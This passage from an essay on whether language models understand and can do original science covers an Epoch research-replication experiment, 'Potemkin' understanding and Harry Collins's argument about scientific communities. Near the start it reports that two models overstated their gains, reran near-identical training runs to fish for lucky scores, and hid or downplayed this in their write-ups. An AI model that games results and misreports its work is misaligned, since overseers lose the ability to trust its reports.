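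Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% if we ignore how much its method slowed training. This improvement seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models claimed more than this. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

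These results fit Deutsch's view that current systems can't create new explanations, but they support it less than they first appear to. The paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and they still failed to match its results. If a model fails even when the idea was in its training data, then coming up with ideas isn't its only problem. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because Epoch chose a human method that had worked, and most researchers who use 3,000 hours of processor time don't produce a successful method either.

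The experiment is better evidence for the view that the process matters. The write-ups described new methods that had raised the scores. Epoch read the models' records of their reasoning and experiments and found that the methods were mostly old and the improvements partly due to luck. Someone who defines understanding as an ability can accept this, because a more demanding test with fresh runs and other tasks would also have exposed the weakness, though reading the records was quicker.

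A similar trial by the company Prime Intellect supports this finding, since none of the several models it tested produced a fundamentally new method. But models are improving fast at more limited tasks, so Epoch's result may soon be out of date. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

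### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Some failures are more puzzling because the model seems to have the knowledge it needs. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time, but even after a correct definition, they failed about 40% of the tasks that required producing or editing an example. One model explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't.

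A person who made this mistake would probably be careless or joking. Mancoridis and colleagues think this is why tests made for people can mislead us about machines. No examiner can ask every question about a concept, so examiners use what they know about how people misunderstand it to choose a few questions that those people usually get wrong.

For example, suppose that pupils summing the numbers from 1 to n make only two kinds of mistake. They either leave out the last number or multiply n by n + 1 and forget to halve the result. For n = 4, the correct answer is 10, the first mistake gives 6, and the second gives 20. A single question is then enough to test a pupil, because any pupil who answers 10 will be right for every other n. But the stored list also gives 10 for n = 4, and it has no entry for n = 101. The question can't show whether the list will be right for other n, because the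 list fails in a way that no pupil does.

A test made for people is therefore valid for a machine only if the machine misunderstands things in the ways that people do. This undermines the argument that a model which passes a law or medicine exam must understand as much as a human candidate with the same marks. That argument infers one ability from another, which we do safely with people every day. The ability view is not affected, since a model that can define a concept but can't use it lacks an ability on Hills's list.

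Functionalists could explain this failure by noting that in people, the state that lets someone define a concept also guides how they use it. If different mechanisms do these jobs in a model, it has no single state with the causal role of understanding. This is close to what Queloz and Beckmann meant by comparing a model to a jury. Block could add that no one could have detected this from the model's correct definitions. The failure also fits Deutsch's view that a system that repeats an explanation hasn't thereby created or understood it.

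Mancoridis and colleagues tested models that are now old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes of this kind. But even a model that usually gets a question right may get it wrong the next time. For example, a model might answer 98% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try, but only 90% of them correctly five times in a row.

That drop might be a sign of shallow understanding, but a system that understood every question and made a random slip 2% of the time would also be right five times in a row only about 90% of the time. To tell slips from misunderstandings, one would have to check whether the errors cluster on particular questions. The kind of error matters too, since someone who misreads a diagram may still understand the subject well. Even random slips matter to anyone who relies on a model, because they make its abilities less reliable.

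### Whether discovery needs a community

The sociologist Harry Collins, who has spent his career studying scientists, thinks that AI systems can't do the most original kind of science. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, he distinguishes closed problems, where everyone agrees what counts as data and as a result, from open ones, where scientists still have to decide this. In the 1980s a program called BACON supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws. Collins objects that its programmers had given it data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to work out which observations to trust.

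Collins would count chess, mathematical problems and predicting the shapes of proteins as closed. He expects computers to beat people at these, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't count against his view. The same is true of another result from 2026, in which GPT-5.6 Sol took about 90 minutes to disprove a statistics conjecture that had been open for decades. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly disproves a 30-year-old statistics conjecture in 90 minutes*, the model combined known methods in an unusual way.

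Collins argues that scientists at the frontier need new words for problems nobody foresaw, and that no individual can create a language alone. The language of a scientific field belongs to the people who work in it, just as English belongs to its speakers, and newcomers learn it by spending time among them. A language model learns from what such groups have already written, so it can imitate a member without belonging to the group.

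The history of the ether gives Collins some support. Michelson's experiments ruled out some theories of the ether but not others, and Nielsen says that Michelson kept believing in the ether until he died. Physicists couldn't decide from the experiments alone whether to repair the old idea or drop it. They had to argue about it, and eventually they stopped talking about the ether.

The best reply to Collins is that nothing in his argument stops a machine from joining the field. A graduate student also begins by reading what others have written, and becomes a member of the field by working with people who correct her. AI systems already work with researchers every day. The physicist Adam Brown, in interviews that HeadTopics summarises, expects these systems to become better than people at both proving and explaining new mathematics. If mathematicians learn from a machine why the Riemann hypothesis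 is true, and adopt the terms it used to explain the proof, it will be hard to deny that the machine helped make their language.

Collins could answer that a model with fixed weights keeps less from such conversations than a student does. That may be true of today's systems, but it results from how people build them. His position allows that people could build systems without this limit, because he says only that nobody has built a convincing imitation of a human yet. He also says he would be satisfied with a perfect imitation that had no consciousness, so his view is much closer to Turing's than to Searle's.

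If Collins is right about people, though, Deutsch's original question needs adjusting. Part of what enables someone to do frontier science would then lie in the group they belong to rather than in their brain, so no theory could find it in the text of a program. At most, someone could determine from the text whether the program could learn from such a group once admitted.
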